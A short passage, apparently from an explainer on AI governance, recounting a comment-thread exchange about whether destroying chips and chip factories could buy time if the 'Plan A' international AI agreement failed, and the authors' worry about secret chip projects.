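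One commenter on the launch post proposed gaining more time by destroying many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, and negotiators could use that time to revive the agreement. One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage if everyone else had given up their chips. The commenter thought spies would probably discover such a project. Plan A's reliance on AI by 2040 therefore comes partly from a decision to keep the chips and the wealth they would produce, and not only from the difficulty of policing a treaty without AI.
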